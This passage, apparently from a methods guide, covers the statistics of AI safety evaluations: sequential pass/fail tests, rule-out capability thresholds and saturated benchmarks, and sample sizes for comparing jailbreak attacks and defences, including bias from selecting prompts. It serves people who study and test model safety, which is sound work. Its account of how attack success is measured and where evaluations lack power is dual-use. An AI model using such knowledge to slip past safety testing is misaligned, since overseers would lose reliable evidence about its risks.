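Guessing strengthens the case for choosing prompts at the pass mark. If the prompts in the example were four-option questions, one at the pass mark would give nearly five times as much evidence as one at the model's own level. A borderline model would often guess the harder question, the one at the model's own level, correctly, so a correct answer to it would be only weak evidence that the model is above the pass mark.

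Early ability estimates can also be badly wrong. In a version of Eggen's simulation with two pass marks, one rule chose questions at whichever mark was closer to the current estimate. It needed an average of 21.8 questions and gave 87.0% correct verdicts, while choosing questions at the estimate itself needed 16.7 and gave 89.9%. The rule probably did worse because early estimates were sometimes closer to the wrong mark.

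### The sequential test on random prompts

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1947, gives a rule for when to stop testing. The evaluator chooses one failure rate that is clearly acceptable and another that is clearly unacceptable. After each response, the evaluator calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far would be at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one. The model fails if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and passes if it drops to β/(1 − α). α is the tolerated chance of failing an acceptable model, and β is the tolerated chance of passing an unacceptable one. If both are 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19.

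Suppose the acceptable failure rate is 1%, the unacceptable rate is 5%, and the evaluator draws prompts at random from a large collection. Each safe response multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5. A model with no failures passes after 72 safe responses, when the ratio first falls below 1/19. Two early failures are enough to fail a model, since 5 × 5 is more than 19.

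| Failures so far | Model fails if the latest failure comes by prompt | Model passes at prompt, if no more failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72 |
| 1 | – | 112 |
| 2 | 8 | 152 |
| 3 | 48 | 192 |
| 4 | 88 | 232 |

A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 49% chance of passing at prompt 72, while a model with a rate of 5% has a 2.5% chance. The average test length is about 113 prompts for the first model and 80 for the second. A fixed-length test with the same error limits would need 181 prompts and allow up to four failures.

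A model that fails about 2.5% of the time takes the longest to test, because each failure cancels about 39 safe responses. The test also doesn't guarantee which verdict such a model will get. The range between the two chosen rates is called the indifference region, and narrowing it lengthens the test. The evaluator would need 291 safe responses in a row to separate 1% from 2%, and 734 to separate 0.1% from 0.5%.

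Lin and Spray (2000), in *Effects of Item-Selection Criteria on Classification Testing*, measured this trade-off by simulating 100,000 people taking a test drawn from a bank of 360 mathematics questions. With a pass mark near the middle of the ability range, widening the indifference region from 0.40 to 0.56 units cut the average test from 65 questions to 38, while the share of correct verdicts fell only from 94.5% to 93.6%. When the pass mark was far above most people's ability, the average test took six questions and 99.1% of verdicts were correct.

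The two error rates can differ. An evaluator who would tolerate only a 1% chance of passing a model with a 5% failure rate could keep α at 5% and set β to 1%. The model would then need 111 safe responses in a row to pass. Evaluators also need to set a maximum test length, because the test could run for a long time on a borderline model. Eggen says in *Computerized classification testing with the Rasch model* that testers always set one in practice. If the test reaches that limit, the evaluator gives whichever verdict the evidence favours, with a higher risk of error.

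### The sequential test on calibrated prompts

With calibrated prompts, the evaluator compares two abilities instead of two failure rates. Suppose a model with θ = 0 should fail, a model with θ = 1 should pass, and every prompt has b = 0.5 and a = 1. The better model responds safely 62% of the time and the worse one 38%. The better model is therefore 1.65 times as likely as the worse one to respond safely, and the worse one is 1.65 times as likely as the better one to respond unsafely.

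Safe and unsafe responses now cancel exactly, so only the difference between their numbers matters. With 5% error rates, the evaluator needs a ratio of 19 in either direction. Since 1.65 to the fifth power is about 12 and to the sixth is about 20, the test ends when one kind of response leads by six. The model passes if the lead is in safe responses and fails if it is in unsafe ones. The test takes 22 prompts on average for a model at either ability and 36 for one exactly halfway between them.

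These numbers depend heavily on prompt difficulty. If the prompts were four logits easier, a model at the pass mark would handle 98% of them safely, and passing would require 158 safe responses in a row. If the prompts were at the pass mark but had a discrimination of 2, a lead of three would be enough, and the average test would take about six prompts.

The calibrated test is quick only because it assumes the calibrated scale is correct. Suppose the evaluator believes every prompt has a difficulty of 0.5, but the true value is 0. A model with θ = 0 would then respond safely half the time, and it would pass the test half the time instead of the intended 5%. Random errors that differ from prompt to prompt do less harm. Thompson describes simulations in which they made tests longer but did not cause more wrong verdicts. In another simulation, fitting a one-parameter model to questions that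 people could guess effectively lowered the pass mark by 1.5 units.

The verdict also doesn't show how often the model would fail in use. A model with θ = 1 passes this test even though it gives unsafe responses to 38% of the prompts, a rate that is high because the evaluator chose prompts on which models often fail. The verdict from the random-prompt test does apply to a failure rate, but only for the collection from which the evaluator drew the prompts. Estimating rare failures among real users from either result is a separate problem.

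An evaluator using calibrated prompts still has to decide where on the scale to put the pass mark. One practical choice is the ability of a deployed model that the developer considers acceptable. The test then checks whether a new model is at least as safe by the same measure.

### A separate pass mark for each prompt

Some evaluators want to know how many prompts on a fixed list a model refuses reliably. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate this by counting the prompts whose refusal rate is above a chosen level, such as 95%. Their method needs no calibration and no data from other models. It works as follows:

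1. Give every prompt the same prior distribution for its refusal rate.
2. For each prompt, calculate *q*, the probability that its refusal rate is above the chosen level. The uncertainty about that prompt is *q*(1 − *q*), and the uncertainty about the count is the sum over all the prompts.
3. Pick the prompt for which one more response is expected to reduce that sum the most.
4. Collect a response, update the prompt's distribution and repeat.

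The method has no formal stopping rule, and the researchers ran it for a fixed number of responses. An evaluator could instead stop once the total uncertainty falls below a set value, or once the probability that the count meets a pass mark is high enough.

The researchers tested the method on GPT-4o mini with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They stored at least 100 responses to each request, then simulated the method by drawing from them. They compared this with going through the prompts in order, using up to 50 responses each. When the chosen refusal rate was between 50% and 80%, the method reached the same accuracy with 54% to 84% fewer responses. At 90%, it never reached and held the accuracy of the simpler approach, and at 95% it saved no responses.

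A strict level removes the saving because even easy prompts take many responses to confirm. Under the prior used in this experiment, the evaluator needs nine refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a prompt's refusal rate is above 80%, and 38 in a row to be 95% sure that it is above 95%. The model refused 95 of the 100 prompts more than 95% of the time, so nearly all of them needed at least 38 responses to confirm, and there were few responses to save.

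The researchers also used the repeated responses to calculate a 90% probability that the model refused at least one of the harmful requests less than 2% of the time. A model with this weakness could still meet a pass mark based on its average refusal rate, because one such prompt in 100 lowers the average by only about one percentage point.

### Showing that a model is below a danger line

In misuse-capability tests, a developer has to show that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. Anthropic calls most of its tests of this kind rule-out evaluations. The tasks are easier than the dangerous activity itself, so a model that scores below the pass mark lacks the capability in question. A model that scores higher may also lack the capability, but the test cannot rule it out.

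Easy tasks work well for this purpose while models still fail them. Suppose the tasks are four logits easier than the danger line and have a discrimination of 1. A model that succeeds at half of them is about four logits below the line, which is a comfortable margin. But a model at the line would succeed 98% of the time, and a model one logit below it 95% of the time. Ten successes in a row would be only about 1.4 times as probable from the model at the line as from the one below it, so a saturated test can't show which side of the line a model is on.

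Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The relevant line in biology was the ability to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic reported that its automated tests for this ability were largely saturated and no longer useful for ruling it out, so it relied instead on expert red-teaming and on uplift trials, which compare people working with and without the model. In one trial, participants with the model did about twice as well as those without it, but the experts did not broadly consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. In another, protocols written with the model's help still contained critical errors. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the line, but acknowledged "a substantial degree of uncertainty".

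Anthropic had a similar problem with its threshold for AI research, which was the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the pass marks on the company's benchmark tasks, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the whole job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it already could with sufficiently powerful tools.

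Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, gives later results on the same kind of task. The last column shows the highest mark listed for each task and the human effort that Anthropic considers equivalent to that mark.

| Task | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Highest mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 372× | 285× | 431× | 300× (40 hours) |
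| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 4.78 | 5.80 | 4.51 | Below 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Speeding up language-model training | 51× | 26× | 70× | Above 4× (4–8 hours) |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 24.7 | 19.9 | 29.6 | Above 12 (4 hours) |
| Writing a compiler for a new language | 70.4% | 76.1% | 85.3% | 90% (40 hours) |

All three models far exceeded the marks for language-model training and the robot. The compiler task was the only one on which all three fell short, and Anthropic noted that its scores still distinguished between recent models. But even that task's mark represents 40 hours of work, much less than a researcher's whole job. Anthropic no longer treats these tasks as critical to its decisions about the danger line.

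Informative items for this pass mark would be research projects that a model only just able to do the job would complete about half the time. These projects would probably take a person weeks or months and include choosing what to try, recovering from failed experiments and working with colleagues. In biology, the equivalent would be realistic but harmless design problems that teams of specialists solve about half the time.

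If no existing model has reached the pass mark, developers can't calibrate such items on models, but they can use people as a reference. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, gave an RNA design task to 57 people with relevant expertise, and Anthropic gave the same task to Sonnet 5. The model outperformed 90% of the participants at predicting how well sequences would function, but its best designs did not beat the 75th percentile, so the task can still measure improvement in design. Anthropic treats success on the task as a necessary but not sufficient sign of the dangerous capability.

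The main obstacle is the number of projects needed. Even if every project were exactly at the line, with a discrimination of 1, the sequential test would need at least six projects, and 22 on average, to distinguish a model half a logit above the line from one half a logit below it. For AI research, Anthropic now relies less on getting the verdict right. Before releasing Opus 4.6, it committed to preparing a sabotage risk report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, to the standard required for models above the line.

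## Comparing two attacks or two defences

A pass mark applies to one model at a time, but much safety research compares two conditions. A researcher may test whether a new attack succeeds more often than an old one against the same model, or a developer may test which of two defences prevents more harmful responses. Statisticians call each condition an arm.

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means missing one in five real differences of that size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating power before running an evaluation. Evaluators can then work out the smallest difference the test could reliably detect and decide whether the test is worth running.

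### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose attack B is stronger than attack A by δ logits on every prompt. If discrimination is 1 and attack A succeeds with probability P, attack B's probability is higher by about δP(1 − P), the shift times the slope of the curve. The signal from each prompt is the squared change divided by the variance of a response:

[δP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = δ²P(1 − P).

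This is δ² times the item information, so it also peaks when P is 0.5.

If each attack gets its own prompts, with one response per prompt, the number of prompts needed for each attack is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [P_A(1 − P_A) + P_B(1 − P_B)] / (P_B − P_A)².

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The table shows the formula's results for a shift of 0.5 logits, which multiplies the odds of success by 1.65.

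| Success rate of attack A | Success rate of attack B | Prompts needed for each attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.3% | 2,550 |
| 10% | 15.5% | 580 |
| 20% | 29.2% | 340 |
| 50% | 62.2% | 250 |
| 80% | 86.8% | 460 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 860 |
| 98% | 98.8% | 4,110 |

Comparing the two attacks takes ten times as many prompts near the floor as at the threshold, and sixteen times as many near the ceiling. The ceiling is worse here only because attack B is stronger. B's success rate is closer to 50% than attack A's when A's is 2%, but further from 50% when A's is 98%.

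Halving the shift to 0.25 logits roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed at the threshold, to about 1,000 per attack. If the attacks differ by half a logit on the ability scale, doubling every prompt's discrimination from 1 to 2 cuts the number needed by about the same factor, to about 65 per attack.

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against for sets of fewer than a few hundred items. For small sets, or rates close to 0% or 100%, an evaluator should use an exact test and check the power by simulation.

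### Running both attacks on the same prompts

In a paired design, the evaluator runs both attacks on the same prompts. If both succeed or both fail on a prompt, that prompt gives no evidence about which is stronger, so McNemar's test (1947) uses only the prompts where the outcomes differ. If the attacks are equally strong, each is equally likely to be the one that succeeds on any of these prompts. The exact version of the test calculates how often a fair coin, tossed once for each of these prompts, would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

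If two attacks differ on five prompts and the same attack succeeds on all five, the p-value is 0.0625. With six such prompts, it is 0.031. A comparison in which the attacks differ on fewer than six prompts therefore can't reach significance at the 5% level, however many prompts the set contains.

If attack B is half a logit stronger than attack A and discrimination is 1, B accounts for about 62% of the prompts on which only one attack succeeds, whether the prompts are easy or hard. Distinguishing 62% from 50% with 80% power takes about 130 such prompts. A hundred test prompts midway between the two attacks' thresholds yield about 51 of them. A hundred on which A succeeds 2% of the time yield about five, and a hundred on which A succeeds 98% of the time yield about three.

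*Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) has examples of both situations. The study tested whether adding a decoy image made a defence more effective, using the same 100 prompts with and without the image. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, one attack's success rate fell from 1% to 0%, which could not have been significant because only one prompt's outcome changed. The other attack's rate fell from 56% to 41%, with a p-value of 0.006. That p-value implies that the outcomes differed on 27 prompts. The attack failed only with the image on 21 of them and only without it on the other six.

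Comparisons of defences also lose data to ties at zero. *SkillShield* (2026), a study of security instructions for coding agents, compared defences across eight families of malware using a signed-rank test, which also discards ties. The test therefore dropped a family whenever both defences reduced the harmful output for that family to zero. In 11 comparisons, one defence did better in every remaining family, but too few families remained for a significant result.

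Pairing and targeting have some of the same benefits. Suppose a model always refuses 37.5% of the prompts in a broad set, always complies with another 37.5%, and is near its refusal threshold on the remaining 25%. Attack B is half a logit stronger than attack A on the prompts near the threshold and makes no difference to the rest.

| Set | Prompts per attack, separate prompts | Prompts per attack, same prompts |
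|---|---|---|
| Broad | 4,060 | 1,020 |
| Only the prompts near the threshold | 250 | 250 |

Pairing removes variation in prompt difficulty, which targeting has already removed in this example. Pairing still halves the number of different prompts the evaluator has to find, from 500 to 250. It should also improve precision on real targeted sets, because prompts with the same estimated difficulty can still differ a lot for a particular model. Wang and colleagues' predicted pass rates were typically off by 25 percentage points.

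Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the benefit of pairing in 40 comparisons between models on a public capability leaderboard. The paired test needed fewer questions every time, by a median factor of 2.15 and a range of 1.33 to 5.39. The calculation replaces the sum of the two variances in the formula above with

P_A(1 − P_A) + P_B(1 − P_B) − 2ρ√[P_A(1 − P_A)P_B(1 − P_B)],

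where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes on the same prompt. Kotawala warns against the shortcut of taking a sample size from a calculator for unpaired data and multiplying it by 1 − ρ. Depending on how the calculator defines its output, this can halve the answer. For rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut can give 515 prompts when the right number is 1,028.

### More prompts or more responses

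An evaluator can also collect several responses to each prompt under each attack. Miller's sample-size formula shows what this achieves:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / d².

In this formula, d is the difference in average success rate that the evaluator wants to detect, and K is the number of responses to each prompt. Each σ² term is the average random variance of a single response, and ω² is the variance between prompts in the true difference between the attacks. Increasing K reduces the effect of the σ² terms but not of ω², while adding prompts reduces the effect of all three.

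Suppose that attack B succeeds 12.4 percentage points more often than attack A on average, a shift of half a logit around the threshold, and that the true difference varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Responses per prompt | Prompts needed | Total responses per attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 |
| 4 | 78 | 312 |
| 10 | 44 | 440 |
| 40 | 27 | 1,080 |

A fixed number of responses is better used on new prompts than on repeats. But collecting several responses to each prompt can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed, which is useful when the bank has few near the threshold. It also saves money when preparing an attack costs more than collecting a response. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that one widely used attack takes 256,000 forward passes to prepare for each prompt. Collecting ten responses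 to the finished prompt takes far less computation.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two sources of variation prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise comes from the randomness of a model's responses, and data noise from the choice of questions. An evaluator who cares only about one list of prompts can ignore data noise and needs only to repeat those prompts. Most evaluators want to draw conclusions about a wider class of requests, so they also need enough different prompts.

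Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, even though this seems to take less compute than repeating each prompt. On a true-or-false test where a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, temperature zero turns every chance below 50% into 0% and every chance above it into 100%. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repetition can no longer reduce it. Prompts near the threshold are affected most because their chances of success change most.

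### Variants of the same request

Researchers often enlarge a prompt set by rewording each request several times or translating it, but such variants are not independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the standard correction for this, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the average number of variants per request, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for variants of the same request. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent prompts. With ten variants of each of 25 requests and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 250 prompts provide about as much information as 68 independent ones. In a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between the differences in outcome. Variants that are all equally easy for both attacks don't make the comparison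 less precise. But if one attack does better on all ten variants of a request for the same reason, those variants provide little more information than a single prompt.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate this correlation from the data. The calculation starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of prompts in the same cluster. The term is positive if both scores are on the same side of the overall average and negative if they are on opposite sides. On Anthropic models, clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large for a reading test with many questions about each passage, 1.88 times as large for a mathematics test with each question in several languages, and 1.1 times as large for a second reading test with far fewer questions per passage.

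Repeated responses to one prompt also form a cluster. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers clustered standard errors partly because treating such repeats as independent makes the standard error too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's (2026) finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, rather than individual paraphrases.

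These corrections can change conclusions. Kotawala tested the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions. Four of the gaps were too small for a test of that size to detect with 80% power. Treating the 14 subject areas as clusters raised that number to six.

None of these methods works well with few clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that clustered standard errors are then too small, and that many benchmarks draw their problems from only two to ten sources. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, only a Bayesian model with an explicit term for clusters gave intervals of the right width at every sample size. A set of 500 prompts derived from eight original requests is therefore a poor basis for comparing attacks, whichever formula the evaluator uses.

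### Whose threshold to target

So far the two arms' thresholds have been only half a logit apart, so a prompt near one has also been near the other. A strong defence can move a model's threshold by several logits. If a defence moves it by three, the model complies with 5% of the prompts at its old threshold, down from half.

About a dozen prompts at the undefended model's threshold are enough to show that such a defence works, but these prompts are poorly suited to choosing between two defences. Suppose one defence moves the threshold by 3 logits and the other by 3.5. On these prompts, the attack success rates are 4.7% and 2.9%, and telling the defences apart takes about 1,760 prompts per defence. With prompts midway between the two defended thresholds, it takes 250.

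The best single target is therefore the midpoint between the two arms under comparison. An undefended model is useful for finding that midpoint only if the evaluator also knows roughly how much each defence adds. A small pilot with prompts spread over several logits can provide that estimate. The pilot responses should not count towards the final comparison, because regression to the mean would distort it.

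If the two arms' thresholds turn out to be more than about three logits apart, half the prompts should be near each threshold, as for any two models with distant thresholds. At a gap of three logits, 100 prompts give a standard error of 0.37 logits for the difference, whether they are split this way or all placed midway between the thresholds. The standard error is 0.51 if they are all at the undefended threshold.

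Evaluators can also change the difficulty by changing the attack. Stanford AIMS Lab treats attack strength as difficulty in the two-parameter model. If two defended models refuse every request under one attack, using a stronger attack with the same requests may reveal a difference between them.

The attack with the highest success rate is not necessarily the best one for testing whether a model is safe. Kaur compares a testing procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones with another that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones. A single failure of the first procedure is stronger evidence that a model is safe than five failures of the second.

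Defences also need an over-refusal test, which Beyer and colleagues found that few studies report thoroughly. The harmless prompts for this test need to be selected separately, near the point where the model starts refusing harmless requests, because a defence can shift that point too.

### Attacks that help on some prompts and hurt on others

The calculations above mostly assume that one attack is stronger on every prompt, but real attacks may succeed on different prompts. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested three versions of one attack on 100 HarmBench prompts and found that some versions succeeded on prompts where others failed. The paper recommends reporting each version's success rate, the mean and best rates, and the union coverage, which is the share of prompts on which at least one version succeeds.

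McNemar's test cannot detect this kind of difference. If only attack A succeeds on 60 prompts and only attack B succeeds on 60 others, the test shows no difference, although a defender would need to deal with both attacks. The average difference also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose attack B's success rate is 25 percentage points higher than attack A's on requests about fraud and 25 points lower on requests about weapons. Attack B will look better on a set that is three-quarters fraud and worse on one that is three-quarters weapons. A targeted set can be skewed in this way unless the evaluator balances its subjects.

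Near the threshold, two attacks can appear complementary by chance. If two identical attacks each succeed independently half the time on every prompt, their outcomes will differ on about half the prompts. Their union coverage, the share of prompts on which at least one succeeds, will be about 75%, but two attempts with either attack alone would achieve the same coverage. An evaluator who suspects that two attacks are complementary should therefore compare their union coverage with that of two attempts with the same attack. Repeated responses can also show whether an attack reliably does better on particular prompts.

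Separate results for each type of harm can reveal a mixed effect, but they require more data. The more categories an evaluator tests, the more likely one is to show a significant difference by chance. *evalci* corrects for this by adjusting the p-values of all the comparisons together. With ten categories, the simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by ten, which raises the number of prompts needed at the threshold from 250 to about 420 in each category.

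### How much current tests can detect

Most published comparisons use far fewer prompts than these calculations show are needed. Beyer and colleagues report that common sets of harmful prompts contain 100 to 500 items and that researchers often use only part of a set, with samples of 40, 50, 100 and 159 in the studies they cite. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. If two attacks' success rates lie on either side of 50% and each attack is tested on its own 50 prompts, the comparison has 80% power only for gaps of at least 27 percentage points. This minimum falls to 19 points with 100 prompts per attack and 9 points with 500.

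*A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) examined 40 papers on safety evaluation and found that only 10% used statistical methods to analyse their attack success rates in more depth.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2024 that reasoning models such as o1 improved on earlier models in both under-refusal and over-refusal. Beyer and colleagues re-examined these results, estimating the figures from a published chart. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts, o1 answered 232 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 222, which was not a significant difference (p ≈ 0.12). On 313 harmful prompts, o1's lead was significant with an automated judge but not with human ratings. Beyer and colleagues add that larger internal tests support the original study's conclusions, so their criticism applies only to the public sets.

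The comparison used an unpaired test because the chart gave only totals. One model failed 18 of the XSTest prompts and the other failed 28. If both models failed at least 13 of the same prompts, the difference would have been significant under an exact paired test. Publishing the outcome for each prompt would let readers run that test without querying the models again.

Kaur used only the size of each of eight benchmarks to calculate its power to detect a fall in a model's harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, had 18.7% power, and AdvBench, with 520, had 22.6%. The largest, a 2,100-question part of SafetyBench, had 59.3%. Reaching 80% would take 4,670 prompts for each model in a two-sided test. A fall from 1% to 0.5% is a shift of 0.7 logits, and detecting the same shift with prompts at the threshold would take about 130. The smaller number applies only if a change that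 halves the harm rate on easy prompts also moves the threshold by 0.7 logits, which an evaluator can't take for granted.

Developers' own tests have the same problem when the format takes a lot of resources to run. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran 98 multi-turn test cases in ten risk areas, with ten conversations per case, and found no statistically significant difference from Opus 4.5 in any area. On suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.6 responded appropriately in 82% of conversations (±11 points) and Opus 4.5 in 86% (±10 points).

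Fifty independent conversations would give margins of about that size. If Opus 4.5's true rate was 86%, the test would have at least 80% power to detect a decline only if Opus 4.6's true rate was about 62% or lower. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 10. Reliably detecting a real difference of four points would take about 1,300 independent conversations per model. At ten conversations per case, fifty conversations would cover only five test cases. Conversations from the same case probably have similar outcomes, so the true uncertainty may be larger than these margins.

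"No significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally safe. To show that they are, an evaluator has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the confidence interval excludes any difference that large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses such equivalence tests. Anthropic's policy experts also read the conversations and found some differences in behaviour. In biology, for example, Opus 4.6 more consistently failed cases about reverse genetics and animal disease models, often by giving helpful but high-level information before it recognised the harmful purpose.

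Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small prompt sets make research faster and cheaper, especially in universities, and are sufficient when an effect is large. They cite a study that needed only 50 prompts to show that its attacks had very high success rates. Small sets are much less suitable for showing that one strong attack is slightly better than another.

### When two success rates are comparable

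Two rates that measure different things can't be meaningfully compared, however many prompts are used. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Conceptual coherence requires the underlying quantities to be comparable. Measurement validity requires each rate to be a valid measurement of its quantity, which depends on suitable prompts and a judge whose errors don't favour either side of the comparison.

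Their main example of the first condition is a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an older one. They sampled 392 responses to each request for the new attack and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, but sampled only one for the older attack. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the two figures do not show which attack is more effective.

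Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could achieve. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues, with no attack applied. For 83% of the requests, at least one of 50 responses was harmful. The best of the 17 attacks in that study had a success rate of 88% on the same model, and most had less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that a new attack that uses many attempts should have to beat simple repetition with the same number of attempts.

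The number of attempts also changes which prompts are informative. An attack that succeeds on a prompt half the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts, so it would succeed on nearly every prompt in a set calibrated on single responses. With 50 attempts, the informative prompts are those on which each attempt succeeds about 1.4% of the time. Evaluators therefore need to calibrate prompts with the same number of attempts they will use in the comparison.

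The second condition can fail because of the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten of Chu and colleagues' requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, and judged one to be a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. A higher success rate on such requests doesn't show that an attack is more dangerous.

Small differences in set-up can affect the success rate as much as the choice of attack. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 100 prompts under several reasonable configurations, varying details such as numerical precision and the formatting around each message. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, but fell to 47% when they left out the system message. Some of that spread may be due to chance, but a researcher who copies a rival attack's success rate from an earlier paper could easily mistake a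 difference in configuration for a better attack.

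## How selecting prompts near the threshold biases results

Choosing prompts by how models have responded to them makes a test more informative but less representative. Some prompts are selected by chance, some because of behavior peculiar to the models that answered them, and some because someone labelled them wrongly.

### Regression to the mean

A model that refuses a request once may comply the next time. Suppose a model's chance of complying varies between prompts according to a Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution, which has a mean of 10% and puts about 62% of prompts below 1%. An evaluator gives the model every prompt once, keeps those it refuses and tries a new attack on them. Without the attack, the model would still comply with 5% of these prompts on a second try, so an attack that does nothing would appear to have a 5% success rate.

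That is enough to produce a false discovery. On 200 such prompts, the useless attack would succeed about ten times, while the original responses were all refusals. If ten outcomes differ and all favour the attack, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.002.

The calculation extends to other selection rules. If a prompt drew *k* unsafe responses out of the *n* used for selection, the expected rate of unsafe responses on fresh tries is

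(k + 0.1) / (n + 1).

| Responses used for selection | Unsafe responses among them | Rate during selection | Expected rate on fresh responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 55% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 37% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 46% |
| 40 | 20 | 50% | 49% |

Prompts that a model complies with once and refuses once in two tries have an average true compliance rate of 37%, rather than the observed 50%, because the pool contains far more prompts with a low chance of compliance than with a high one. These prompts are still worth choosing because, with a discrimination of 1, they give an average of about 0.17 units of information each, compared with 0.045 for a random prompt from the pool and 0.25 for one exactly at the threshold.

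In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) collected five responses from Qwen 2.5 7B to each of 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts, then ran the prompts again with 150 responses each. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failures in the first run, 790 (16%) had at least one in the second. For Gemma 3n E4B, the same was true of 214 of 5,610 prompts. The reverse also happened by chance, as 8 of the 84 prompts that Gemma failed in the first run produced no failures in the second. The overall failure rates barely changed, moving from 7.50% to 7.54% for Qwen and staying at 0.63% for Gemma. A stable overall rate therefore doesn't show that the rate for a selected subset will be stable.

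Judge errors probably explain some of the new failures. The judge agreed with a human rater on only 80% of 200 responses, and 150 responses per prompt give it many chances to record a false failure. But the new failures also followed a pattern. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the first run's results and the content of the prompts, and used it to rank the prompts with no failures so far. Of the tenth of these prompts ranked riskiest for Qwen, 41% went on to fail. An evaluator with only a few responses per prompt can therefore choose prompts better by also looking at how the model handled similar ones.

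The main remedy is to set aside the responses used for selection and collect new ones for the comparison. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) studies what changes when users move between versions of commercial models. It screened benchmarks for items that at least one model answered correctly 10% to 90% of the time, and kept the screening data out of its main analysis.

A test of an attack also needs a control arm, in which the model receives the same prompts without the attack. In the example above, both arms would show a success rate of 5%. If the attack gets ten attempts per prompt, the control arm needs ten too, because even without the attack, the model would comply at least once in ten attempts with 19% of the prompts it had refused.

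The control and treatment arms also need the same sampling settings. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 chat models 100 harmful requests with no attack applied. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures had raised many prompts' chance of success per attempt from almost zero to a small value, which made at least one success more likely over 49 attempts.

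If an evaluator estimated item parameters from the old responses, collecting fresh responses does not correct those estimates. When prompts are chosen with a small panel, their discrimination estimates are inflated, which is another case of regression to the mean. Correcting this requires priors or a second panel.

### Bias against the models used for selection

Fresh responses remove the luck in a model's earlier failures, but the model's habits remain. Suppose two models each fail a share *f* of a pool, and their outcomes on the same prompt have a correlation of ρ. Of the prompts that the first model failed, the second will fail a share

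f + ρ(1 − f).

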